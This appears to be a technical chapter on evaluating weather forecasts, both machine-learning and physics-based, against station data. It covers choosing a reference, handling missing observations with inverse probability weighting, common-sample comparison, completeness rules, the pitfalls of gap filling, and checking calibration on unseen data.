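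Checks that use no weather model avoid the circularity. An evaluator can apply physical limits, compare a reading with earlier ones from the same station or with its neighbours, or compare a rain gauge with radar. These checks are also sometimes wrong, for example when a thunderstorm hits one gauge and misses the rest. Judging stations by their longer-term record also helps. ECMWF updates its list of excluded stations monthly, and people make the final decision. Excluding a station with a persistent fault removes its ordinary readings along with its extreme ones, so this distorts the sample less than deleting single surprising values.

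An evaluator who uses a model-based filter should report the scores with and without it, and how many of the rejected readings would have counted as extremes.

### Record heat and the choice of reference

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the reference can matter. The study compared two machine-learning ensembles from Google, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. It defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. It scored all cases against these fixed thresholds rather than selecting cases by the observed extremes.

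All the forecasts started from operational analyses, and the main reference was the hour-zero state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Against that reference, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records at 72 hours was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

With ERA5 as the reference, the ranking partly changed. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the AI models had the better one at 84 hours. The two references often differ on which cases were records. The operational state contains 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Many of the differences are in mountains and along coasts, where the finer operational grid shows detail that ERA5 smooths out. The AI models had learned this detail from operational data and gave high probabilities to records that ERA5 does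 not contain. These forecasts counted as hits when scored against the operational state but as false alarms when scored against ERA5.

Other results followed the same pattern. A version of WeatherGen's underlying model trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020 did worst against the operational state but clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble against ERA5. EMOS trained on the operational state improved the overall CRPS by 14% at 72 hours against that state, but by almost nothing against ERA5.

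Wessel and colleagues used an extension of Ferro's corrected Brier score, which estimates how often one reference reports a record when the other does not and adjusts the score for these errors. The AI models scored better whichever reference was treated as the truth. This is weaker evidence for the AI models than it seems. With ERA5 as the truth, the corrected score should approximate the score computed directly against ERA5, but Wessel and colleagues also computed that direct score, and it favoured the physics-based ensemble for records at 72 hours. The extended score is also no longer proper, and it becomes unreliable when the two references disagree too often.

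The station measurements are better evidence. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, took the forecast for each one from the nearest land cell within 30 km, and defined records by the station's own history. Neither AI model had trained directly on these measurements, although both references had assimilated them. The table gives the improvement over the physics-based ensemble in the Brier score for records.

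| Model | 72 hours (night over most land) | 84 hours (day over most land) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WeatherNext2 | 10% | 19% |
| WeatherGen | 7% | 16% |

The AI models kept their lead when scored against station measurements, but at 72 hours it was less than half as large as when they were scored against the operational state. Some shrinkage is expected, because representativeness error adds to every model's penalty and so reduces the relative differences between models.

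The difference between a grid-box average and a station measurement also helps to explain why all the ensembles missed so many station records, because a box average cannot reproduce the hottest spot in the box. Between 50% and 52% of these records were above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were above every member of the physics-based one. Against the operational state, the shares were only 9–21% for the AI ensembles and 39–45% for the physics-based ensemble. The matching procedure that Wessel and colleagues describe also has no height correction, so forecasts for stations well below the model's terrain would tend to be too cool.

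The station test used the raw physics-based ensemble as its baseline. Post-processing trained on station measurements would correct local biases and add the missing spread, which would probably narrow the gap. Wessel and colleagues call for a comparison of the two kinds of model after both are corrected this way.

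## When station observations are missing

Even a station with the right height, units and quality checks does not report every hour of the year. Pagano, Casati and colleagues (2024) held workshops and polls with operational staff from six countries, and report in *Challenges of Operational Weather Forecast Verification and Evaluation* that incomplete and uncertain observations were among the five main problems.

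A gap can affect an evaluation in three ways, and each needs a different response.

| What is missing | Example | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The observation that verifies a forecast | A thermometer fails, so nobody knows the temperature at the valid time | Leave the case out, find out why readings are missing, and reweight the rest if the gaps favour certain weather |
| A station report that a forecast needs as input | The report arrives after the forecast has to start | Run the forecast without it, as the service would, and score the result |
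| One of the compared forecasts | A computer failure cancels the 00 UTC run of one model | Compare the models on the cases they share, and report how often each one failed |

One broken station can affect both a forecast and its verification, because its reports may be used for both. A reading that arrives too late to be used as input can still verify the forecast. Many stations store their readings when the data link fails, and the operator recovers them days or weeks later. An evaluator should wait for these readings before scoring, but must not use them as input to a retrospective forecast that would have started without them in operation.

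### Why the reason for a gap matters

Readings are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on the weather or the forecasts. Occasional hour-long dropouts in a data link come close to this. The remaining cases are then a fair sample of the year, so the evaluator loses only some precision. Gaps from routine maintenance are a less clear case, because technicians prefer to visit mountain stations on fine days.

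Readings are missing at random given known conditions if the chance of a gap depends only on things the evaluator knows for every case, such as the date or the forecast wind speed. Suppose a mountain station reports every day in summer but only on some days in winter. If the weather doesn't affect which winter days are missing, the scores for each season are sound, but a plain average over all available days gives summer too much weight. A station that closes for the whole winter is harder to deal with because it provides no winter scores.

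Readings are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the known conditions. For example, if an anemometer breaks in the strongest gusts, then of two days with the same forecast, the one with weaker gusts is more likely to have a reading.

The available readings are not enough to determine which of these situations applies, because that depends on the missing values. Evidence has to come from other sources, such as neighbouring stations, repair logs and radar. If a neighbouring station recorded its strongest gusts of the year while the anemometer was down, the gap is probably related to the wind.

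### Thirty storm days

A few missing observations can change which model appears better. Suppose a station's year has 335 calm days and 30 stormy ones. Model A is slightly better on calm days, and Model B is much better in storms. The table gives each model's mean CRPS.

| Days scored | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 335 calm days | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 30 storm days | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| All 365 days | 1.164 | 1.161 |
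| 335 calm days and 15 remaining storm days | 1.086 | 1.108 |
| The same 350 days, with each storm day counted twice | 1.164 | 1.161 |

Over the full year, Model B scores slightly better than Model A. If half of the station's storm readings are missing, Model A appears to be 2% better, and both models look better than they are. The comparison still looks fair because both models are scored on the same days.

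In the example, counting each remaining storm day twice restores the true scores and order, because the 15 remaining storm days have the same mean scores as the 15 lost ones.

The ranking is sensitive to missing readings because model B's advantage comes from a few storm days. Model A gains 0.05 on each calm day, or 16.75 over the year. Model B gains 0.6 on each storm day, so it needs readings from at least 28 storm days to rank first. Losing three storm-day readings, less than 1% of the year's total, is enough to reverse the ranking.

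A simpler remedy is to report the calm and stormy scores separately. Readers can then see that the choice between the models depends on how much storms matter to them.

### Inverse probability weighting

Counting storm days twice is an example of inverse probability weighting. Let Sᵢ be the score of case i and πᵢ the probability that its observation is available. The weighted mean score is

Σ (Sᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ Σ (1/πᵢ),

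where both sums run over the available cases only. In the example, π is 1 for calm days and 0.5 for storm days, so the weights are 1 and 2. The reasoning is short. A case enters the upper sum with probability πᵢ and contributes Sᵢ/πᵢ when it does, so its expected contribution is Sᵢ, the same as if no reading were ever missing.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator knows the probabilities or can estimate them well.
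- Every case has some chance of being available. No weight can restore the winter scores of a station that always closes in winter.
- Among cases with the same estimated probability, the gaps are unrelated to the scores.

For a real station, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from information that exists on every day, including days without a reading. Forecast wind speed, the season and readings from neighbouring stations are better choices than the station's own wind measurements, which are missing on those days. The evaluator can use these conditions to sort the days into a few groups, then take the share of days with a reading in each group as the estimated probability. The groups must be the same for all models.

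The last assumption fails when the worst storms cause the gaps. Suppose the 30 storm days consist of 15 moderate storms, with a mean CRPS of 2.4 for Model A and 2.2 for Model B, and 15 severe storms, with a mean of 3.6 for Model A and 2.6 for Model B. The averages over all storm days are still 3.0 and 2.4. If the station loses its readings from all the severe storms and the evaluator gives the moderate ones a weight of 2, Model A still appears better, with a weighted score of 1.115 against 1.145 for Model B. Weighting would help only if the evaluator could tell moderate from severe storms by some other means and had readings from at least a few severe ones.

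Weighting also makes the score noisier. The standard error of an average over 15 storm days is about 41% larger than that of an average over 30. If only three of the 30 remained, each would have a weight of 10, and the comparison would depend mostly on those three days. It is then more honest to say that the station's observations cannot show how the models perform in storms.

### A test with uneven sampling on purpose

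*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, October 2026) shows how well the weights work for rain forecasts when the probabilities are known exactly. Metzl and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to produce 20-member ensembles of radar images over Germany from satellite images, for lead times up to 30 minutes. Developers of such models often choose mostly rainy cases for training and testing because heavy rain is rare. Metzl and colleagues did this deliberately and recorded the probability of accepting each case.

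A completely dry case had a 0.4% chance of entering the test set, so its weight was 250. If a tenth of the area had rain at 1 mm per hour, the chance was about 13% and the weight about 8. Cases with widespread rain always entered the test set. For comparison, Metzl and colleagues drew a second test set of the same size, 122,644 cases, giving every case from May to October 2020 the same chance of selection.

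The table shows results for the model trained on mostly rainy cases. The frequency bias is the number of times the model forecast rain divided by the number of times the radar showed it, using a radar reflectivity threshold of 10 dBZ. The table uses a version of the CRPS that ignores differences below this threshold.

| Measure | Even test set | Rainy test set, unweighted | Rainy test set, weighted |
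| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency bias | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| Critical success index | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.198 |
| CRPS above 10 dBZ | 0.63 | 3.91 | 0.64 |

The model forecast light rain far too often, but without weights it appeared to forecast rain too rarely on the rainy test set. Applying the weights recovered the correct values almost exactly.

The uneven sample also led to the wrong choice between versions. Metzl and colleagues varied a setting that controls how strongly the satellite images influence the forecast. As they raised it from 1 to 2 and then 4, the CRPS on the rainy test set improved from 3.91 to 3.52 and then 3.45. On the even test set, it got worse, from 0.63 to 0.67 and then 0.92. Weighted scores from the rainy set again agreed with those from the even set, and both were best at the lowest setting.

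These gaps depended on the outcome itself, which normally makes them the hardest kind to correct for. The correction worked because Metzl and colleagues had set the acceptance probabilities themselves. They point out that it cannot work for SEVIR, a widely used collection of storm cases, because its compilers selected events in a way that gave other cases no chance of inclusion. When an anemometer breaks at a real station, the probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated. The study confirms the formula but does not test such estimates.

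Metzl and colleagues also use a result by Gneiting and Ranjan to explain why selecting cases by outcome is so damaging. If a case with outcome y enters the test with probability proportional to w(y), the forecast with the best expected proper score is no longer the forecaster's true distribution p(y), but one proportional to w(y) × p(y).

If a station fails in storms, scoring only the days with readings rewards forecasts that understate the danger. Suppose a forecaster believes that damaging gusts have a 20% chance, and the anemometer survives such gusts half the time but always works otherwise. Among the days with a reading, the share with damaging gusts is 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%. The forecaster would therefore get the best expected Brier score by announcing 11% instead of 20%.

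Rank histograms have the same problem. In the rain study, the histogram showed too many ensemble members with rain for the even test set and too few for the rainy one. Metzl and colleagues did not weight their histograms, but an evaluator can in principle do so by adding each case's weight to its bin instead of adding 1.

### The common sample

A missing forecast causes a different problem, because it affects one model and not the others. Suppose two models are identical, with a CRPS of 1.0 on 335 calm days and 3.0 on 30 storm days, but the second fails to run on 10 of the storm days. If the evaluator averages each model's CRPS over all the forecasts it made, the first gets 1.164 and the second 1.113, so the second looks 4% better because it failed on difficult days.

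The usual remedy is to score the forecasts on the common sample, the station and time pairs for which the observation and every compared forecast exist. Here the common sample has 355 days, and both models score 1.113 on it. In the verification software METplus, restricting the comparison in this way is called event equalization. Halley Gotway (2018) explains in *History for METviewer* that, for each point on the horizontal axis, such as a lead time of 24 hours, the METplus plotting tool METviewer finds the cases available for each model and keeps only those that all models share. She describes the logic as very simple in theory but confusing in practice.

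The explanation answered a question from a user at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, who wanted to compare four models. Two ran to 84 hours, one to 60 and one to 36. With event equalization on, all four curves stopped at 36 hours. With it off, each curve extended to the end of its model's forecast, but the curves might not have covered the same days.

As a compromise, Halley Gotway outlined comparing all the models up to the last lead time of the shortest-running one, then dropping that model and comparing the rest at longer lead times. METviewer did not offer this option at the time. An evaluator who writes code for it should mark the lead time at which a model drops out. Cases that were missing only for that model return to the sample at that point, so the other models' curves may jump for no meteorological reason.

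Start times also have to match. Some models run every hour and others every six hours, so Halley Gotway suggests limiting the comparison to 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC if event equalization is off. To test whether one model is better than another, he recommends plotting the difference between them. METviewer turns on event equalization automatically for these plots.

The common sample shrinks as more models are added. If each of ten models independently lacks 3% of the cases, only 74% of the cases remain. Adding a model that lacks many cases can therefore change every other model's score. A good solution is to score all the models on the common sample in one table, then compare the most important pairs again on all the cases each pair shares.

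The cases missing from the common sample may also be difficult ones. In the example with identical models, the common sample excludes a third of the storm days, so the comparison is fair but both models look better than they would over the whole year. If the models performed differently in storms, their ranking could change too. The evaluator can weight the common sample by the method used for missing observations.

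A common sample also hides one model's failures. A user who gets no forecast on a storm day has to use something else, perhaps the previous day's run. If that older run has a CRPS of 3.5 on the 10 failed days, the second model's service has a mean CRPS of 1.178 over the year, against 1.164 for the first. The first model therefore provides the better service, even though the two are equally good when they run. An evaluation for choosing between services should include this calculation.

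### Averaging over pairs or stations

When some stations report more often than others, the averaging method also affects the result. For example, a station that reports hourly produces 8,760 readings a year, while one that reports every six hours produces 1,460.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRPS at the hourly station | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| CRPS at the six-hourly station | 2.00 | 1.60 |
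| Average over all pairs | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Average of the two stations | 1.50 | 1.35 |

Model A scores better if we average over all pairs, which gives the hourly station six times the weight, but Model B scores better if we average at each station first and then across stations, which weights the stations equally. Both methods are valid, but the second is usually closer to what an evaluator wants to know, because a station's reporting schedule is unrelated to how much its forecasts matter.

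Averaging the scores within each station first, and then across stations, also protects against bias when some stations are missing more readings than others. If a mountain station with large errors is down at random for half the year, the average over all forecast-observation pairs improves even though the forecasts have not, while the average across stations stays about the same. In effect, this method is inverse probability weighting with one probability per station. It does not correct for readings a station loses during storms, and the result is noisier because a station with only 20 readings counts as much as one with thousands.

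Weighting stations equally gives more weight to regions with more stations. In the European data that Donner and colleagues used, the network is much denser in Germany than in many other countries, so both kinds of average mostly describe the regions with many stations. Averaging within grid boxes or countries first would reduce this effect.

For some measures, calculating a score at each station before averaging changes what the score measures as well as how the stations are weighted. In *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model*, Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad compared Pangu-Weather with physics-based models at 183 Norwegian stations. They calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each station and then averaged the results, which removes each station's own bias. If they had pooled all the errors first, a model that was too cold in the valleys and too warm on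 the coast would have had a larger standard deviation because its bias differed between stations.

Bremnes and colleagues also compared the highest forecast value with the highest measured value at each station. This kind of comparison is especially sensitive to missing readings. If the hottest day of the year has a forecast but no reading, and the evaluator takes the forecast maximum over all days, the model's maximum will seem too high. Bremnes and colleagues avoided this by using the same times for all models, in both training and evaluation. Their final comparison had 602,909 cases, about 90% of the possible combinations of station, day and lead time in 2022.

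### Completeness rules

Most evaluators exclude stations or days with too many gaps. Bremnes and colleagues kept only stations that had more than 75% of their reports over two years. For GEM-2, Rauba and colleagues computed daily values from hourly readings only for days with at least 20 valid hours. *WIND-Bench* (2026), a set of wind measurements from the United States, includes only stations with at least a month of data in the year and flags every 24-hour window that is missing more than half of its readings.

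Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed rules in *M2Weather*, a benchmark for station forecasts. They sorted 17,173 stations into three reliability tiers using five years of hourly data. For the top tier, a station needs at least 82% of the hours for each of five variables. In roughly nine months out of ten, all five variables must have at least 60% of their hours. The length of gaps is also limited, and no outage of the whole station may last more than 90 days. The middle tier accepts 20% for a single variable if the average over all five is at least 65%. The remaining stations go into a reserve pool.

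All these rules let some harmful gaps through.

| Rule | A gap that still passes |
| --- | --- |
| More than 75% of reports in two years (Bremnes and colleagues) | A closure every December, January and February, which leaves 75.3% |
| At least 20 valid hours a day (Rauba and colleagues) | Four missing hours around dawn, when the temperature is usually lowest |
| At least a month of data in the year (*WIND-Bench*) | An outage of eleven months |
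| Top tier (Li and colleagues) | The loss of half of 30 storm days, which leaves 96% of the year |

The right threshold for missing hours depends on the quantity. The four missing hours allowed by the 20-hour rule rarely matter much for a daily mean temperature, but they can for a daily minimum. If a station reads −3 °C at 03:00 and its next reading is −2 °C at 08:00, the recorded minimum is −3 °C even if the temperature fell to −6 °C at dawn. For a daily rain total, a single missing hour may contain all the rain. It would be better to require readings around the usual time of the minimum for daily minima, and a complete day for rain totals.

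Stricter rules can also make the tested stations less representative. Only 2,504 of the 17,173 stations reached the top tier. Li and colleagues could confirm that 35.5% of these belong to the Global Basic Observing Network, an international network with agreed reporting standards, compared with 19.4% in the reserve pool. A test on top-tier stations therefore tends to cover places with well-maintained equipment. Forecasts may be worse elsewhere, because weather centres have fewer good observations there to start their forecasts from.

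A station's overall completeness percentage can hide gaps during storms. The evaluator should also calculate availability for each season and for days with strong forecast wind, heavy forecast rain or extreme forecast temperatures. A station with 96% of its readings overall but only 50% on windy days needs weighting or a warning. It also helps to repeat the comparison with looser and stricter completeness thresholds to see whether the ranking depends on which stations are included.

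### Why gaps in the verifying data should stay empty

Dataset builders often fill gaps because many machine-learning programs need complete series. Li and colleagues used linear interpolation for gaps of up to 12 hours and filled longer ones with the ERA5 value from the nearest grid point. Filled values make up 2.6% of their global dataset and 5.6% of the European one, where 11.2% of pressure values were filled.

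Filled values are unsafe for scoring forecasts. Linear interpolation, for example, misses any peak or dip between two readings. Suppose a station reads 12 °C at 08:00 and 14 °C at 21:00 on a sunny day, and the readings in between are missing. Interpolation gives about 13 °C for 15:00. A forecast of 22 °C for that hour may have been exactly right, but it would count as a 9 °C error, while a forecast that missed the warm afternoon would score well.

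Filling gaps in station observations with reanalysis values favours models that resemble the reanalysis. Suppose two models both have an RMSE of 2.0 °C against the station, and ERA5 has an RMSE of 1.5 °C. Model A was trained on ERA5, so its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with ERA5's, while Model B's errors are uncorrelated with ERA5's. If ERA5 supplies 5.6% of the verifying values, the measured RMSE becomes 1.99 °C for Model A and 2.03 °C for Model B. This 2% difference comes entirely from the filled values and is as large as many improvements that developers report.

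Height differences can make the errors much larger. Li and colleagues' pressure conversion changes the unit but does not correct for height, so a filled pressure value at a station 200 m below the ERA5 terrain would be about 24 hPa too low.

Filling missing values can also leak future observations into a forecast's inputs. Suppose a station has no readings from 10:00 to 15:00, and a forecast starts at 12:00. If the gap is filled by linear interpolation, the input for 12:00 depends on the 16:00 reading, which the forecast is supposed to predict. Inputs may include filled values only if the filling method uses no data that arrived after the forecast started. Repeating the last available reading meets this condition.

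Li and colleagues give every value a code that marks it as measured, interpolated or taken from ERA5. An evaluator can therefore train a model on the complete series and score it only against the measurements. Datasets without such codes are not suitable for a final evaluation.

### Missing inputs in daily use

Some forecasting systems need current station reports to run, but a weather service must issue a forecast even when reports are missing. The evaluation therefore has to include days with gaps and whatever fallback the service would use on them. The archive usually has fewer gaps than the forecaster faced, because it also contains reports that arrived too late for the forecast.

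OAT, Donner and colleagues' network for estimating current weather between stations, receives a zero for each missing value and a marker showing that it is missing. A learned gate then controls how much the station's readings change the estimate. OAT does this separately for each variable, so a station with a broken rain gauge can still contribute its temperature.

In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed station readings at random while training the first of two networks in ObsCast, a Microsoft system, so that the network would cope better with sparse and irregular reports. ObsCast forecasts up to 18 hours ahead from stations, satellites, radar and weather balloons, without any data from a physics-based model. In the United States it uses temperature readings from more than 16,000 stations. The first network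 turns the observations into gridded fields, and the second learns from these fields to make the forecasts. Only the second network runs in daily use, so its forecasts need a separate test with missing reports.

The simplest way to test the effect of missing observations is to withhold stations at random, but real outages are rarely random. If 30% of the stations are missing at random, there is only about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) that a given station and its four nearest neighbours are all missing. After a regional power cut, all five may be missing together, probably during the storm that caused the cut.

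The best test uses a log of when each report arrived. For every start time, the evaluator gives the system exactly the reports that had arrived by then. Without such a log, the evaluator can copy the pattern of gaps from past outages, or remove all the stations in a region or in one operator's network at once. The evaluator should report scores for these cases separately as well as in the overall average, because a system can fail whenever a storm disrupts the network and still have a good average over a year.

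### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the gaps could have changed the result. For the station with 30 storm days, the report could give the following:

- **Availability:** 350 of 365 readings overall, 335 of 335 on calm days and 15 of 30 on storm days, with the definition of a storm day.
- **Cause:** what the operator's log says about the 15 gaps, and whether neighbouring stations recorded stronger winds during them.
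- **Scores:** 1.086 for Model A and 1.108 for Model B without weights, 1.164 and 1.161 with them, and the separate results for calm and storm days.
- **Forecasts:** the number of failed runs of each model, the size of the common sample and the fallback for failed runs.
- **Inputs:** the share of start times with incomplete station reports, and the scores for those cases.
- **Methods:** the completeness rule, the way of averaging across stations, and confirmation that no filled values entered the verification.

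## Why calibration must be checked on data the model has not seen

The result of checking a forecast's stated uncertainty against station readings depends heavily on which pairs of forecasts and readings the evaluator uses. A post-processing method or neural network estimates its uncertainty from its errors in the training period, and those errors are smaller than the ones it will make later. Its intervals can therefore contain the right share of the training readings and still be too narrow for later ones.

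### Two error variances in linear regression

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression. Suppose a correction predicts a station's temperature using an intercept and weights for the ensemble mean and other predictors, with p coefficients in total. Least squares fits these coefficients to n past cases, and the readings scatter around the true relationship with variance σ².

Each training reading pulls the fitted line towards itself. The strength of this pull is the case's leverage, h. If the reading had been 1 °C higher, the fitted value for that case would have been h °C higher. The leverages of the n training cases add up to p, so their average is p/n.

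The fitted value has an error of its own, with variance σ²h. In a training case, this error is correlated with the scatter of the reading, because the reading helped to determine the line. The covariance is σ²h, so the difference between reading and fitted value has variance

σ² + σ²h − 2σ²h = σ²(1 − h).

A new reading with the same predictor values had no influence on the line. The covariance is zero, and the variance is

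σ² + σ²h = σ²(1 + h).

Averaged over the cases, the error variance is σ²(1 − p/n) for the training observations and σ²(1 + p/n) for new ones. A developer who estimates forecast uncertainty from the average squared training error therefore uses the first variance when the second is correct. The table shows the effect for n = 40 and σ = 1 °C, assuming that the six extra predictors in the right-hand column are useless.

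| | p = 4 | p = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated standard deviation | 0.95 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Standard deviation of new errors | 1.05 °C | 1.12 °C |
| Training cases inside the 90% interval | 90% | 90% |
| New cases inside the 90% interval | 86% | 80% |
| New cases in each end bin of a 10-bin PIT histogram | 12% | 16% |
| Mean CRPS, training cases | 0.54 °C | 0.49 °C |
| Mean CRPS, new cases | 0.59 °C | 0.64 °C |

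The 90% interval extends 1.645 stated standard deviations to each side. With ten coefficients, that is 1.42 °C, or only 1.27 standard deviations of the new errors. If these errors are normally distributed, the interval covers 80% of new cases instead of 90%. The useless predictors improve the training score but worsen the score on new cases.

These figures assume that the true relationship is linear, that the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, and that new cases have the same predictor values as the training cases. In practice the predictor values differ, and Rosset (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proves that for least squares this increases both the bias and the variance of the prediction error. The calculation also does not account for variation in the stated standard deviation between training samples. For normally distributed predictors, allowing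 for both the new predictor values and this variation lowers the coverage to about 85% with four coefficients and 77% with ten.

The real gap is also larger for two other common reasons. Errors on neighbouring days resemble each other, which has much the same effect as a smaller n. Choosing the best four predictors out of 30 also gives the developer more freedom to fit the data than the four coefficients suggest.

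The textbook correction is to divide the sum of squared errors by n − p instead of n, which makes the estimate of σ² correct on average. This fixes only half of the problem, because errors in the coefficients also add to the error of new forecasts. In the example, the correction would raise the coverage of new cases to 88% with four coefficients and 86% with ten.

### Why the training histogram looks flat

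The fitting procedure removes the faults that a PIT histogram is meant to reveal. When EMOS is fitted by minimum CRPS, raising the coefficient a slightly shifts every forecast upwards and changes the CRPS of each case at a rate of 1 − 2 × PIT. At the best value of a, these rates average zero, so the PIT values of the training pairs must average exactly 0.5 and their histogram can't show an overall bias, however poor the forecasts are.

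Fitting the variance coefficients similarly adjusts the width of the forecast distribution to the training data. If the developer fits EMOS by maximum likelihood, the squared errors divided by the forecast variances average exactly 1 over the training pairs. Minimising the CRPS also adjusts the width to the training data, but does not guarantee an average of exactly 1.

Once fitting has set the centre and width of the forecast distribution, only its shape can still be visibly wrong on the training data. Temperature errors are usually close enough to normal that the training histogram comes out roughly flat. It would be just as flat with ten useless predictors, so a flat training histogram is almost no evidence of calibration. A clear fault in the histogram is evidence of miscalibration, because it remains even after the model was fitted to the same data.

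### Ensemble recalibration with rolling windows

Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, measured the effect in real forecasts and tested a remedy. They note that forecasters usually use the fitted coefficients as if they were the true ones.

For a regression on the ensemble mean alone, theory provides the exact correction. The usual forecast is a normal distribution with variance s², the error variance estimated with the divisor n − 2. The corrected forecast has the same centre but is a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and squared scale

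s² [1 + 1/n + (m − m̄)² / Σ(mₜ − m̄)²],

where m is today's ensemble mean, the mₜ are those in the training data and m̄ is their average. The bracket is the 1 + h of the derivation above, computed for today's forecast, so the distribution widens when today's forecast is unusual. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal because s is itself an estimate.

Siegert and colleagues show the size of the correction using an example with 20 training cases and a forecast one standard deviation from the training average. The bracketed term is then 1.10. The 90% interval becomes only 11% wider, but the probability of a reading more than three stated standard deviations away rises from 0.3% to 1.0%.

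EMOS has no such formula, so they approximate the correction with a bootstrap. They draw a new training set of the same size at random from the original pairs, allowing repeats, and refit EMOS to it. They repeat this many times and average the resulting normal distributions. Where the refitted coefficients differ, the averaged distribution is wider and has heavier tails.

They first applied the exact formula to forecasts of annual mean temperature from a Canadian climate model for each year from 1991 to 2010, basing each correction on the preceding 25 years. When they ignored the uncertainty in the coefficients, the PIT histogram was U-shaped and the 90% intervals contained 81% of the observations. When they allowed for it, the histogram was almost flat and the intervals contained 89%. With two coefficients estimated from 25 cases, the theory predicts that ignoring this uncertainty would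 reduce coverage to about 87%, so something else probably added to the shortfall. One possible cause is the trends they removed from the data beforehand, which were also estimates.

The largest test used 8,879 daily 48-hour temperature forecasts, from May 1990 to September 2014, for a grid point near New York. The ensemble had ten members, and the reference was the weather model's own analysis, not a station. For each day, Siegert and colleagues fitted EMOS to a rolling window of preceding days and made 50 bootstrap refits. With a 50-day window, too many values fell in the outer bins of the PIT histogram when uncertainty in the coefficients was ignored. The bootstrap made the histogram flatter but left the forecasts slightly too wide. Some bias remained in both versions.

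Including the uncertainty improved the scores with short windows and also with windows of hundreds of days. It also changed which window was best.

| Score | Best window, coefficients treated as exact | Best window, uncertainty included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic score | 400 days | 50 days |
| CRPS | 60 days | 50 days |

A short training window adapts to the seasons and to model upgrades, but its coefficient estimates are noisy. If the forecast doesn't account for this noise, its tails are too thin, and the logarithmic score penalises each miss in the tails severely. The long window protected best against such misses. Once the bootstrap added the missing tail probability, the short window's ability to adapt mattered more.

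In the regression example with ten coefficients, widening the forecasts to the correct width raises coverage from 80% to 90% but improves the mean CRPS by only 1.4%. An evaluator who looks only at the mean CRPS can therefore miss serious overconfidence.

The daily test covers one location, and the bootstrap treats neighbouring days as independent. Siegert and colleagues mention that resampling whole blocks of days would avoid this. The correction brought no gain in some cases, such as seasonal forecasts of European temperature, but they found no case where it made forecasts worse on average.

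### Spread learned from training errors

A neural network has far more coefficients than EMOS, and the p/n formula no longer applies because developers use various techniques to keep the weights from fitting every detail of the training data. Scores still differ between training cases and new ones, and Baran and Mihalina (2026) report both in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*. They trained networks on 2017 ECMWF temperature forecasts for 122 European stations, with lead times up to five days, and tested them on 2018. Coverage in the table is the share of readings that fell inside an interval that should contain 96.2% of them.

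| Forecast | CRPS 2017 (training) | CRPS 2018 (test) | Increase | Coverage 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | 1.17 °C | 1.20 °C | 2% | 69.6% |
| One small network for all cases | 0.94 °C | 1.02 °C | 8% | 93.6% |
| One larger network for all cases | 0.86 °C | 0.95 °C | 11% | 94.4% |
| A larger network for each lead time | 0.82 °C | 0.96 °C | 17% | 94.1% |
| A small network for each station | 0.89 °C | 0.96 °C | 7% | 93.6% |

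The raw ensemble was not trained on these readings, so its 2% increase indicates how much harder 2018 was to forecast. The networks' scores worsened by much more. The version with a separate network for each lead time had the best training score but came third of the four in the test, probably because each network was trained on only a twentieth of the data. About 6% of the test readings fell outside the networks' intervals, when only 3.8% should have. Overfitting may not explain all of this excess, because Baran and Mihalina assumed a normal distribution, whose tails may be too thin.

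Machine-learning weather models trained on the CRPS have the same problem. In training, the network makes two or more forecasts of the same case, and the score is best when their spread matches the size of their errors. The network therefore learns a spread that suits its errors on the training data. Rasp and colleagues write that WeatherNext 3 calibrates its spread to its training skill, which in practice is better than its skill in evaluation. If errors on new data are 10% larger than training errors, nominal 90% intervals will contain about 86% of observations.

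Their remedy is a technique they call epistemic dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal connections or units, so that each selection, or mask, leaves a slightly different network. WeatherNext 3 uses the masks differently in training and in forecasting:

- In training, the members for a given case share one mask, and their differences come only from random noise that the model receives as an input. The network must learn a spread that matches its errors without any help from dropout.
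- In forecasting, each member gets its own mask at every time step. The differences between the masks add spread that was absent in training.

If the members also had different masks in training, the differences between masks would provide part of the required spread, and the network would learn to produce less spread from other sources. The masks would then add no extra spread to the forecasts.

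Rasp and colleagues say the technique "proved important in preserving ensemble spread", because WeatherNext 3 is larger than its predecessor and combines two separately trained networks instead of four. They do not report scores with and without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The technique was evidently not sufficient for the intensity and size of tropical cyclones, for which WeatherNext 3 was generally more underdispersed than WeatherNext 2. Rasp and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the cyclone data. The method does not ensure that the added spread equals the missing spread, so developers still have to check the result on unseen data.

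The size of the gap can also depend on lead time. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, trained networks on the CRPS to predict the weather 12 hours, one day, three days or five days ahead in a single step. At the two shorter lead times, the validation score generally kept improving during training. At three and five days, it improved at first and then got worse, while the training score kept improving. The pattern appeared in several network designs.

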